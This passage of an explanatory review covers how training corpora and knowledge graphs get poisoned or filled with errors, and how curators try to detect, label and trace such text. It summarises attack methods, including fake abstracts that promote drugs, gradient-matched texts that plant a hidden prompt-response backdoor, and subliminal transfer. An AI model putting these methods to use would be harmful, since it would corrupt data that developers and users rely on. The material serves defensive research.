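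On test data, 91% of the program's predicted "may treat" relations were correct, as were 79% of its predicted "may cause" relations. These figures are rough because the test contained few examples of either. A relation counted as correct if it agreed with Wikidata, a general database that anyone can edit. Yu and colleagues also imported another 877,000 triplets directly from Wikidata. Alber and colleagues apparently used a later release of Yu and colleagues' database, which has relations that the first release lacked and may have lower error rates.

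The 91.9% recall was measured on new false articles that were not in PubMed when the program compiled the graph, so the graph could not have absorbed their claims. The figure therefore does not cover errors that the model and the graph share. If half of a model's false statements came from papers that the graph had also absorbed, the screen would pass all of those statements, and its recall would fall to about 46%.

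The problem is worse if a curator uses the graph to vet the medical literature itself, because a false claim may be in the graph only because of the PubMed paper under review. The screen that Alber and colleagues tested would then accept the claim, since it checks only whether the triplet exists. Yu and colleagues' system does record which sentences and documents each triplet came from, so a curator could ignore any triplet that rests only on the paper under review, or require support from two papers by different research groups.

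### One abstract among millions

Somebody could also poison the database on purpose. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested how much a single fake paper could change. They built a knowledge graph containing 59,927 drugs, diseases and genes from the abstracts of 3,818,528 medical papers. Researchers use such graphs to look for new treatments. A program scores and ranks drugs by their relevance to a disease, including drugs that no paper has yet connected with it.

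Yang and colleagues then developed a system called Scorpius, which writes a plausible abstract meant to promote a chosen drug for a chosen disease. They tested it on 400 drug-disease pairs, adding one abstract at a time to their copy of the collection and rebuilding the graph. One abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten in 71.3% of pairs.

This is possible because most drug-disease pairs have no direct link in the graph. When papers suggested different relations between the same drug and disease, the program that built the graph took a majority vote. A fake paper about a well-studied pair would be outvoted. But researchers rarely publish a paper to say that a drug is unrelated to a disease, so no other papers contradict a fake one about an unstudied pair. The 250 poisoned documents in the backdoor experiment worked for much the same reason. This may also be why Yang and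 colleagues found rare and new drugs easier to promote.

The 71.3% figure doesn't apply directly to a screen like the one for medical answers, which looks up one particular triplet. Scorpius is designed to raise a drug's rank, and it may add a link other than the one between the drug and the disease. In an experiment closer to the screen's case, Yang and colleagues took real abstracts, swapped in the names of a drug and a disease that had no link in the graph, and gave the results to four extraction programs. The programs reported a relation for at least 30% of 2,000 such pairs. A false triplet of this kind would be enough for the screen to pass the matching claim. However, BIOS used a different extraction program, which Yang and colleagues didn't test.

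Scorpius had much less effect when Yang and colleagues used the strictest of three filters for suspicious links, but that filter also removed many real links and made the graph less useful. Peer review also made poisoning harder. A graph built from bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before review, was easier to poison than one of the same size built from reviewed papers. Larger graphs with more kinds of entries were also harder to poison, although Scorpius still worked on the largest, with 120,000 entries, when the filter was lenient.

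Asking a language model to spot the fakes was less successful. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to filter the abstracts, 78.2% of the fake ones passed even its strict setting. People also had trouble telling the fakes from real abstracts. This is not very surprising, since a false result can be well written, and neither GPT-4 nor a human reader can repeat the experiment.

Getting a fake paper into a reviewed journal takes more effort than adding an abstract to a copy of a dataset, and the experiment did not measure that step. But many programs that build knowledge graphs also read preprints, which anyone with a plausible manuscript can post. A database also would not expose a paper about something that doesn't exist, such as the invented disease bixonimania, because the paper would have no earlier entry to contradict.

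### Databases that copy from one another

When two databases agree, a curator still has to check whether one got the claim from the other. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) points out that biological databases often take data from one another and can pass on errors. In one case, scientists misinterpreted an enzyme's function in the 1990s, and databases and papers repeated the mistake for more than 20 years. A study of 37 well-understood enzyme families found wrong labels in several databases, affecting up to 80% of the entries in some of the larger groups.

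Programs assign many of these labels by copying them from similar proteins, without an experiment on the protein being labelled. A copied label can then be copied again to another protein. In 2017, about 214,000 proteins in the database UniProt had a unique code for the reaction they speed up, but only about 7,000 of those codes, or 3%, were based on experimental evidence. The others may still be right, since similar proteins often do similar things. But a thousand entries with the same label may depend on one experiment, just as many web pages about the bridge may depend on one tourist guide.

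Pop and colleagues do not think such errors have greatly damaged biology so far. Biologists usually confirm a result in the laboratory before they rely on it, and some errors cancel out or disappear in the volume of data. A screen for model answers has no laboratory step, so it is less protected against these errors than a biologist is.

### Retracted papers and outdated findings

Journals retract papers when they discover serious errors or fraud, but a claim that a database took from a retracted paper stays in the database until somebody removes it. Reactome, a database of human biology compiled by experts, now checks its references against PubMed's labels and the Retraction Watch database, which lists retracted papers. Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* that 62 of 39,806 references had been retracted and that 51 of these were unusable. The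 curators revised 66 of the 90 biological reactions that depended on them, removed 18 and left 6 unchanged.

These are small numbers for a database with more than 15,000 reactions. Ragueneau and colleagues suggest this is because Reactome cites a few authoritative papers for each process instead of everything published about it, and relies on at least two independent experts whenever possible. BIOS, by contrast, was built from as many papers as its program could read. The Guide to PHARMACOLOGY also compares its references with about 28,500 retraction labels and marks the affected papers with a warning.

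Such a check can find only papers that a journal has already retracted. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, studied 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found a median delay of 21 months between publication and retraction. A database compiled this year will contain papers that look sound now but that journals will retract in two years. Curators therefore need to repeat the check regularly.

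A retracted result can also reach a database through other papers. Systematic reviews combine the results of many trials, and Xu and colleagues found 847 that had included retracted trials in their calculations. They repeated 3,902 of these calculations without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them, so a treatment that had seemed to help now seemed to harm, or the reverse. The result gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. Calculations based on few trials changed most often. Reviews with distorted conclusions had informed 157 guideline documents for doctors.

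If a program extracts "drug, may treat, disease" from one of those guidelines, a search for retracted papers will not find anything wrong, because nobody has retracted the guideline. The curator would have to follow the guideline's references back to the trial. A model can also learn the claim from the trial, the review and several guidelines, in different wording each time, so deleting the retracted paper from the corpus removes only one of these sources.

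A curator also cannot rely on a language model to identify retracted papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. The models had no web access, but all the retractions dated from well before the end of their training data. The models classified between 82% and 88% of the papers as not retracted. When they correctly identified a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

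Asking several models would have helped little, because they mostly failed on the same papers. All three missed 125 of the 161 papers, compared with about 98 if their errors had been independent. Thelwall considers it reasonable to assume that their training data overlapped. The models did much better when the text itself contained the retraction notice. Three other articles had titles beginning with "RETRACTED:", and when given the full text, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine answers.

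Chatbots can also wrongly describe valid papers as retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a list that included papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a very large number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also described almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with only about 4.5% of valid papers by other researchers with the same surname and initial. The chatbots seem to have relied partly on the author's reputation, which is a poor guide to whether a particular paper has been retracted.

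Some false statements in the literature were honest conclusions that later work overturned, and journals usually have no reason to retract the papers that made them. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* gives the example of the protein STK19. Biologists once classed it as a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules, but it has no kinase activity and turned out to help repair DNA. The older papers are still in the archives and outnumber the newer ones that correct them, so models may go on repeating the old conclusion. If a program builds a graph from all of these papers, the graph could list both functions, and a screen that used it would then pass either answer.

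## Recording where text came from and filtering it

A curator who cannot check every claim can at least keep track of every document. A text's provenance is the record of where it came from, when someone collected it and what has happened to it since. People often expect to be able to tell from this record whether the text is the one somebody reviewed, whether it came from the source it names, and whether it is true.

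Suppose a local council publishes a page about a bridge, a historian reviews it and a curator later downloads it for a training dataset. If someone edits the page after the review, the curator gets text that nobody reviewed. If a stranger has bought the council's lapsed web address, the curator gets the stranger's text under the council's name. And if a council clerk typed 1931 instead of 1913 and the historian missed it, the curator gets the wrong date from a genuine, unaltered page.

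### What hashes, signatures, snapshots and logs establish

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a date in the file from 1913 to 1931, or adding a space, produces a very different hash. A curator who has the hash of the reviewed page can compute the hash of the downloaded copy and compare the two to check whether the files are identical.

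A hash is only as reliable as the place the curator got it from, since anyone who can replace a page may also be able to replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures address this problem. The publisher computes a signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature is strong evidence that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but it is not evidence that the statements in the file are true.

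A dated snapshot is a stored copy of what a web address returned at a certain time. A collection log lists what happened to the text afterwards, including which program extracted it and who edited it. If a stored scan reads 1913 and the final text reads 1918, the log helps the curator find the step that introduced the error.

| Record | Is it the reviewed text? | Is it from the named source? | Is it true? |
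|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | yes, if the hash came from the reviewed copy | no evidence | no evidence |
| Signature | yes, if the reviewer signed that copy | yes, if the key belongs to the source and nobody stole it | no evidence |
| Dated snapshot | yes, if the reviewer worked from the snapshot | partly, since it records what the address returned | no evidence |
| Collection log | partly, since it lists later changes | partly, since it lists the address used | no evidence |

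The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. It warns that these credentials alone do not let anyone determine whether the content is "true".

Provenance records can still help a curator find falsehoods. If the records show that three pages giving 1931 came from one publisher, the curator knows not to count them as three sources. When one page turns out to be poisoned, the curator can use the records to find everything else from the same source.

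### Keeping a record of each document

The record should start when the text is collected, because dates and addresses are hard to reconstruct later. For each document, the curator notes the address, the date, the licence and every later change, along with the version of the program that made the change. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool that keeps such records for scientific datasets. It links each file and its SHA-256 hash to the processing steps and to the people or systems responsible for them. The tool's strictest setting requires complete provenance, a published licence and a minimum score for how easily others can find and reuse the data. A dataset could meet all of these requirements and still contain a false statement, such as the 1931 date for the bridge.

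A text's licence affects security. A curator who is allowed to redistribute the text can publish a stored copy, so that everyone trains on the same version. Without permission, the curator may have to publish only the web address, and whoever controls that address can change the text later. However, requiring a clear licence excludes every page that doesn't state one.

Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the hashes for ten billion documents would fill only 320 gigabytes. Deciding what to do when a hash doesn't match is harder. The agencies tell downloaders to discard the file, but for the captioned images in Conceptual Captions 3M, this rule would discard 62% of the files that were still online, most of them probably harmless.

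Web pages are likely to fail hash checks even more often, since a visitor counter or a new menu changes the file. A curator can reduce the problem by hashing the extracted text as well as the original file. But a corrected spelling mistake still changes the text's hash, and a new version of the extraction program may change the hashes of millions of pages at once. A better method is to store the reviewed text and compare it with the current text when a check fails. The curator can then accept changes in formatting and look more closely at changes in names, dates and numbers. This keeps more pages in the dataset but takes more storage and labour.

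A hash check also needs a reviewed original, which a page newly found by a crawler doesn't have. The agencies acknowledge this limit. Hashing the page on arrival makes later tampering detectable, but if the page already gave 1931, a matching hash shows only that the error hasn't changed.

### Comparing snapshots over time

Comparing snapshots can show when a statement appeared. If the bridge page gave 1913 for eight years and switched to 1931 shortly before a crawl, the curator should check the date. The change might be a correction, so it isn't proof of tampering. Graf and colleagues suggest a version of this check for comments, which would flag pages where users had added text between two crawls.

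A curator could also accept only encyclopedia text that has stayed up for at least two days. This would block many false edits timed to land just before a dump, but few ordinary errors. Of every 100 reversed edits in xcollazo's count at Wikimedia, the 55 that people caught within 48 hours were online for at most 110 days in total, while the 13 that lasted more than a year were online for at least 4,745. If edits arrive at a steady rate, a copy made at a random moment contains them in proportion to these totals, so the quickly caught ones make up at most about 2% of the edits in the copy that people will later reverse.

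The agencies recommend that sites such as Wikipedia copy their articles in random order, or freeze edits until reviewers have checked them. Both measures force an attacker to keep a false edit in place for longer. But, as the agencies point out, they work only if a reviewer recognises the edit as false. Delays also make the corpus less current and hold up honest corrections along with vandalism.

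### Separating comments and ranking sources

Graf and colleagues suggest comment-aware extraction, in which the program treats comments as a separate text, so that they no longer benefit from the quality of the article above them. The curator can then delete the comments or filter them more strictly.

Deleting comments is simplest, and it would affect only about 3.4% of crawled pages. But sometimes an article has the wrong year and only a reader's comment corrects it. On a question-and-answer site, deleting everything users wrote would leave almost nothing. The program may also fail to recognise comments on sites with unusual software.

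Graf and colleagues also suggest provenance-aware filtering, which flags pages where people can post without an account or gives those pages less weight in training. By their figures, such pages make up about 0.8% of crawled pages, so even dropping them all would reduce coverage only slightly. The benefit may also be small, because an attacker can often open an account. Graf and colleagues propose these defences but do not measure how well they work.

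The same idea can be used to rank all sources by who can change them. I would put a library's scans of old printed material at the top, followed by pages that only named staff can edit, then sites where users edit and others review the changes, and then pages anyone can edit. A web address that recently changed owner belongs at the bottom, whatever its earlier reputation. A page may also need separate ranks for its article and its comments.

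Such a ranking, like the "stable" labels for The Pile, gives little protection against honest errors, and it would put a misprint in a 1913 newspaper near the top. A strict cut-off would also remove much more of the useful text on some subjects than on others. Plenty of tightly controlled sources discuss aspirin, but the best account of the bridge may be on a hobbyist's open website. Languages with little text online face a similar problem. Graf and colleagues note that an attacker could more easily fill a large share of the text in such a language, yet its developers have the least text to spare.

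### What quality classifiers measure

A quality classifier is a program that scores how closely a document resembles text that developers want. They typically train it to recognise features such as similarity to Wikipedia or educational value. The Dolma 3 corpus, which Graf and colleagues used to test their planted comments, relies on a simple and fast type called fastText. Leaving out some details, it represents each word $x_i$ by a list of numbers $v(x_i)$, averages these lists over the $n$ words of the document $d$, and computes a score:

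$$q(d) = \sigma\!\left(w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(x_i) + b\right)$$

Training determines the values of $w$, $b$ and the word representations, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. A page passes if its score is above a threshold, which Dolma 3 sets separately for each topic.

Replacing 1913 with 1931 changes one of the $n$ terms, which on a 500-word page has only one five-hundredth of the weight in the average. The change also need not lower the score, since good encyclopedia articles contain both years. More elaborate classifiers take word order into account, but if their training examples are labelled for style or usefulness, the labels don't directly teach them which date is right, so fluent false statements still pass.

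These classifiers are still useful against spam and badly garbled text. They also remove some falsehoods that are poorly written, along with accurate statements by people who write badly. A curator could check what accurate information is being lost by reading a sample of the rejected pages on a subject with few sources.

Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run publicly released filters on a text before planting it. A developer could keep the filter secret to hinder such attacks, but this would make the corpus harder for outsiders to audit and might hide careless selection.

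### Behaviour that appears nowhere in the corpus

Filtering and searching both depend on finding something suspicious in the text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training corpus.

Their method relies on the fact that different texts can shift a model's parameters in similar directions during training. Bouaziz and colleagues worked out which way training on the secret pair would push the parameters, then constructed other texts that would push them in nearly the same direction. They measured the match with a cosine:

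$$\cos\Bigl(g_{\text{secret}},\; \sum_{i} g_i\Bigr)$$

Here $g_{\text{secret}}$ is the direction for the secret pair and $g_i$ is the direction for the $i$-th constructed text. The cosine is 1 if the combined texts have exactly the same direction as the secret pair and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. Training on well-matched texts changes a model in much the same way as training on the secret pair would.

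Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens. They counted a token of the secret response as learned if it was among the model's 20 most probable predictions. A random token from the 49,136-token vocabulary has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of meeting this criterion, so all five tokens of a response would meet it by luck about once in $10^{17}$ attempts. At a poison rate of 0.003% of training tokens, the largest model learned every token in five-token responses, the middle one 80% and the smallest 20%. Fine-tuning on another billion clean tokens did not change these results.

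The number of poison tokens again seemed to matter more than their share of the corpus. In a test with one secret response, Bouaziz and colleagues kept the poison at about 150,000 tokens while increasing the corpus from 5 to 20 billion tokens, and accuracy fell only from 25% to 20%. This fits the 250-document result, where the poison also had no competing text.

Bouaziz and colleagues present the method mainly as a way for dataset owners to detect that someone has trained on their data. This version would be easy to stop as an attack, because the constructed texts were visibly garbled and a standard quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. The secrets were random tokens, and they did not test whether similar texts could make a model answer 1931 when people ask about a bridge in ordinary language. Competing true statements might make that much harder.

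A corpus can still be harmful even if a curator searches it for a false statement and finds nothing. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, even though the defender could know exactly how the poison had entered the dataset. The attack builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even when the text never mentions that trait. If a filter can't detect anything in the text, a record of which model wrote it may be the curator's best reason for leaving it out.

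### What audits of dataset records found

Most of the large audits examine licences rather than accuracy, but they give some idea of how well people keep records. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets back to their sources and creators. On GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code, models and data, more than 70% of the licences for popular datasets were unspecified. Searching papers and other pages reduced the share to 30%, so much of the missing information existed but was not listed with the data. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% were listed under the wrong category of permitted use, often one more permissive than the creator had intended.

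Popular datasets are more likely to be documented. *SIEVE* (2025) cites an audit which found that only 30.9% of dataset repositories on Hugging Face had a non-empty description page, but that these repositories accounted for 95% of downloads. This is reassuring for developers who use only well-known datasets, but less so for those who combine hundreds of small ones. Even a non-empty page may omit when the data was collected or how it has changed since.

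Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, tried to trace data from datasets to models to finished applications. Of 152,246 Hugging Face models, they could link only 39,942, or 26%, to any training dataset, even when they counted datasets listed for the models it was built from. They could match 10,193 of the 12,514 dataset names they collected to an actual dataset. If someone discovered a poisoned dataset, they often could not identify its users from these public records.

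They then examined 1,015 datasets labelled with a permissive licence, which allows almost any use under a few conditions. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of them, and only 2.3%, or about 23 datasets, had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the models trained on those datasets, 27.59% preserved the notice, though this figure comes from few cases. None of these audits measured how much of the data was false. But if a required notice usually gets lost between dataset and model, a voluntary note such as "opening year not checked" seems unlikely to survive.

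### Official rules and guidance

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Enforcement was due to start a year later, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

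The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name large public datasets and describe their other sources, including text written by AI models. For text they crawled themselves, providers must give the collection period and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains. Providers don't have to disclose individual works or the exact mix of sources, and the requirement normally doesn't cover documents that a system retrieves while answering questions.

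The summary is meant to help people exercise legal rights, such as copyright and data protection, and the Commission also hopes it will help researchers study a model's limitations. It is not detailed enough for checking a particular fact. A small local-history site would probably not reach the top 10% of domains. Even if it did, the summary would list the site but not which pages the provider had used, their content or who could edit them.

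Early compliance was poor. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. They searched before enforcement was due to begin, so the number may have risen since.

The joint security guidance deals more directly with poisoning, but it is voluntary. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. The issuing agencies advise organisations to record all changes in a signed log that nobody can rewrite, and to check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop training and audit the data. These measures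 would detect a change made to the bridge's date after collection.

The advice on false content is weaker. For crawled data, the agencies recommend consensus, such as trusting an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but a falsehood copied across many sites could still pass. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Going by the 250-document result, that would do little against a backdoor. Extra text is more likely to help against a planted falsehood if it states the correct fact, and general web text will rarely mention the bridge.

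The agencies also want curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. Nobody could honestly promise that for trillions of tokens. The agencies call filtering at this scale a best-effort task and say it is impractical to prescribe exact methods. They advise organisations that cannot do the necessary checks to avoid crawled data until there are better ways to establish trust. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could follow that advice, but a company pretraining a general-purpose model would have to give up most of its corpus.

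## Labelling doubtful text instead of removing it

A curator who doubts a page could keep it in the corpus and attach a label, such as its web address or a warning that it is false. The accurate parts of the page would stay available, and a model might learn to discount the rest. Experiments so far suggest that warnings have very little effect. Source labels can change how much a model learns from a text, but they may also make it more likely to learn a falsehood from a trusted source.

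### Warnings that training ignores

Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in a model using thousands of synthetic documents. They tried opening each document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. Both warnings reduced the effect of claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model could interpret the warnings, since it readily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy.

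Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier warnings in *Negation Neglect*. They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that presented it as true. In a second set, they added several sentences before and after the text to warn that the story was false and that nobody should believe it. A third set also had a warning immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

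They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, for each claim and asked it 50 questions about that claim. The table shows how often the answers treated the claim as true.

| Training documents | Answers treating the claim as true |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 2.5% |
| Claim with no warning | 92.4% |
| Claim with warnings before and after the text | 88.6% |
| Claim with warnings and the correct facts | 39.9% |
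| Claim denied within the sentence (two claims only) | 0% and 7% |

Repeating the warning around every relevant sentence made little difference. But when the researchers put the documents with warnings in the prompt instead of training on them, the original model treated the claims as true only 15.3% of the time. They found the same gap between prompting and training in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

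Milder labels also failed. Mayne and colleagues marked claims as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true, and trained a smaller Qwen model on them. The share of answers treating the claims as true rose from 12% to over 97% with every label. A curator who keeps the April Fool's story about the bridge and marks it as fiction, or notes that the year is probably wrong, could therefore still teach a model that the bridge opened in 1931.

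Adding the correct facts, such as the name of the real Olympic champion, only partly solved the problem and helped least with the more plausible claims. The best results came from documents that denied the claim in the same sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". The 7% was for Brennan Holloway, an invented person who the documents said was not a dentist. The model denied the claim in open answers but still tended to fill in "dentist" when a question left a gap for the occupation, apparently because the many denials had linked the name to the job.

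Slocum and colleagues also had success turning the false documents into chats that each began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suspect the model had learned them as part of a role. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, so a curator would have to turn every doubtful page into a conversation.

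This method may also have side effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model to give false answers under instruction can cause misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers want. The experiment used 12 facts for which the original model strongly preferred the true answer, so the risk may be smaller for a bridge the model knows nothing about, but the experiment does not settle that.

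### Why a warning can fail

The next-token loss offers a partial explanation. Let $w$ be a warning and $c$ the false text that follows it. Training on the document lowers this quantity:

$$-\log p_\theta(c \mid w)$$

The formula covers only the probability of the false text after the warning. Users normally ask questions without the warning, and the document does not determine how the model should answer them. The model could lower the loss either by learning to produce the claim only after a warning or by learning the claim as a general fact.

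Mayne and colleagues checked whether a model could learn to predict documents without adopting the claim in them. They trained one on documents with repeated warnings about an invented eruption of Vesuvius in 2015. They also gave it 150 questions about the eruption, with example answers that denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model rejected the claim but still learned to predict the documents. Its loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same level as without the extra questions.

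This solution did not last once the researchers dropped the questions and continued training on the documents. The model quickly started to assert that Vesuvius had erupted. They conclude that training is biased towards solutions in which the claim is true, but they do not explain why. A denial within the sentence may work better because the model then has to predict the denial as part of the statement, and the false claim never appears on its own.

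### Whether pretraining would be different

The main experiments used fine-tuning, and several online commenters on the paper doubted that pretraining would give the same results. One argued that if models generally ignored such context, they would struggle to tell fiction from fact, yet they know that Harry Potter is not real. Another pointed out that pretraining mixes very different texts in each batch. A model that accepted a false claim outright would get worse at predicting the true statements, so training should favour using context to keep the two separate.

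One of the researchers replied that many documents explicitly describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any label. The argument about mixed batches is stronger, but it depends on the corpus containing enough true statements. For the small bridge, pretraining would also include few statements to counter a page that gives 1931 under a warning.

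Readers also questioned the training method. Mayne and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their results held when they varied the number of added parameters, but they did not train the whole model. Lower learning rates, which make each update smaller, might also change the results.

Models may also have seen too few documents of this kind to learn what the warnings mean. If so, they might learn from pretraining on many labelled falsehoods, together with other documents that explain why the claims are false. The researchers tried a small version of this and got mixed or negative results.

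Retracted papers offer a rough natural test of labelling, because journals often leave the text online under a retraction notice. In early, unpublished checks, the researchers found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusion, yet reported the retraction when asked about the paper. However, the model may have learned the conclusion from copies without the notice. This evidence is too weak to show that warnings fail in pretraining, but there is no good evidence that they work either.

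### Source labels and learned trust

A source label lets a model learn from the rest of the corpus how well that source's statements predict other text, without marking any text as true or false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration that this can change later learning. In their experiment with two meaningless tags, a model made more use of new statements with the tag that had always marked accurate ones.

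Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that after a first round of training in which one tag proves accurate, training on a new statement with that tag moves the parameters in a direction that also helps the model answer questions about the statement. Their measurements support this explanation, though they do not consider it complete. The effect grew with model size and shrank with larger batches. It also depended on word order, and in one test a new tag worked better than the trusted one, which they could not explain. Curators should therefore not expect source labels to give them precise control over how much a model trusts a text.

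In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied more natural cues. They wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, for example with one set of facts in newspaper style and another in social media style. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on both versions and checked which one it assigned a higher probability. This was the newspaper version in 60.7% of comparisons with social media and 63.9% of comparisons with novels, where 50% would mean no preference. The model also tended to assign higher probability to correctly spelled text than to text with spelling mistakes.

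They then tested where such preferences come from by attaching two sets of invented newspaper names to some biographies. For one group of people, most of the other biographies agreed with the first set of newspapers. The model then preferred that set's facts about a second group of people, for whom there was no other evidence. When both sets had equal support, it showed almost no preference. Li and colleagues also reversed the original preference for newspaper style over novels by making the other training text agree with the novels. The model had learned which sources agreed with the majority of the text, which can itself be wrong.

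These findings seem to conflict with the result from Slocum and colleagues that naming respected institutions made no clear difference. But Li and colleagues used two sources that gave conflicting versions of the same fact, while Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents that all supported one claim. So much consistent repetition may hide a modest preference between sources.

Developers can add source labels to pretraining by putting each page's web address in front of its text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes a method that does this for most of training, then leaves the addresses out at the end so that the model also works without them. The method made pretraining up to 33% faster. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.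 Labels for topic or quality gave no noticeable speed-up.

Neither result measures whether a model rejects false claims from poor sources, so faster learning is not evidence that it does. The failure of quality labels is still discouraging, because they are the closest of these labels to a note that a page is doubtful. Source labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), a study using artificial languages, found that models trained with such labels did worse on short prompts, which gave them little context for working out the kind of text. They did about as well as ordinary models on longer prompts, but a question about the year a bridge opened is usually short.

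### When a trusted source is wrong

If a model learns more from a trusted source, it may also learn more from that source's mistakes. Suppose a statement from a respected archive has as much influence as $r$ statements from ordinary pages. If only the archive gives 1931 and two ordinary pages give 1913, the earlier formula for competing statements becomes:

$$P(1931) = \frac{r}{r + 2}$$

With no extra trust, $r$ is 1 and the wrong year gets a third of the probability. If $r$ is 3, the wrong year gets 60% and becomes the model's most probable answer. These numbers are invented, but they show how a label that helps on most subjects could do harm on a subject with few sources.

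Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a small version of this risk. In their training data, 95% of the statements with the trusted tag were true and 95% of those with the other tag were false. The model learned more from the false statements with the trusted tag than from the true statements with the other tag, even though questions and answers in the same data contradicted those false statements. The researchers warn that widespread misconceptions and conspiracy theories could poison models by appearing to have consistent support.

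The risk is still an inference for real sources in pretraining, because none of these experiments placed the same falsehood under a reputable address and an obscure one during pretraining and compared the results. Two studies of finished models suggest that the concern is reasonable. Schuster and colleagues' finding that models prefer government sources shows that source names can sway an answer, at least in a prompt. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process both images and text associate different levels of credibility with different news outlets. It warns that someone could exploit this to make false content look credible or to suppress accurate content.

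A single rating per source is also too coarse. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites earlier work that found a source's credibility depends on the claim. A curator who adds source labels should therefore check obscure claims from trusted sources more often, because the label may add the most credibility to errors in those claims.

### What to do with fact-checks and debunkings

A page that debunks a false claim has to mention it. Removing every page that contains the claim would therefore remove the corrections too, and these may be the only pages on an obscure subject. Removing them all could also leave a model less able to recognise that the claim is false when a user repeats it.

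The wording of a correction matters a good deal. A curator can reasonably keep "The bridge did not open in 1931; it opened in 1913" because it denies the error and gives the correct year. A page that retells the false story for ten paragraphs under the heading "False" is much closer to the documents that misled the models in *Negation Neglect*. The risk grows if text extraction removes the heading, or if the developer splits the page and the heading ends up in a different piece from the story.

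For pages like this, I would rewrite the false passages so that each sentence contains its own denial, and state the correct fact as often as possible. A language model could do the rewriting, but someone should check a sample, because dropping one "not" turns a correction into a falsehood. The curator should also keep the original page and a record of the changes. If few people have seen the false date, it is simpler to write only that the bridge opened in 1913. The dentist example suggests that denying an unfamiliar claim can create a new association.

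Good debunkings may also counteract false pages elsewhere in the corpus. One of the researchers behind *Negation Neglect* recalled an unpublished test in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it in the same sentence that stated it. After training, the model almost never asserted the most implausible claims. The wrong year for a bridge is much more plausible, so the result may not apply to it.

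Another option is to leave the false words in the text but exclude them from the loss. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested this method, which they call SLUNG. If $m_k$ is 1 for the tokens to exclude and 0 for the others, the loss for a document $d$ becomes:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_{k:\, m_k = 0} \bigl[-\log p_\theta(d_k \mid d_1, \dots, d_{k-1})\bigr]$$

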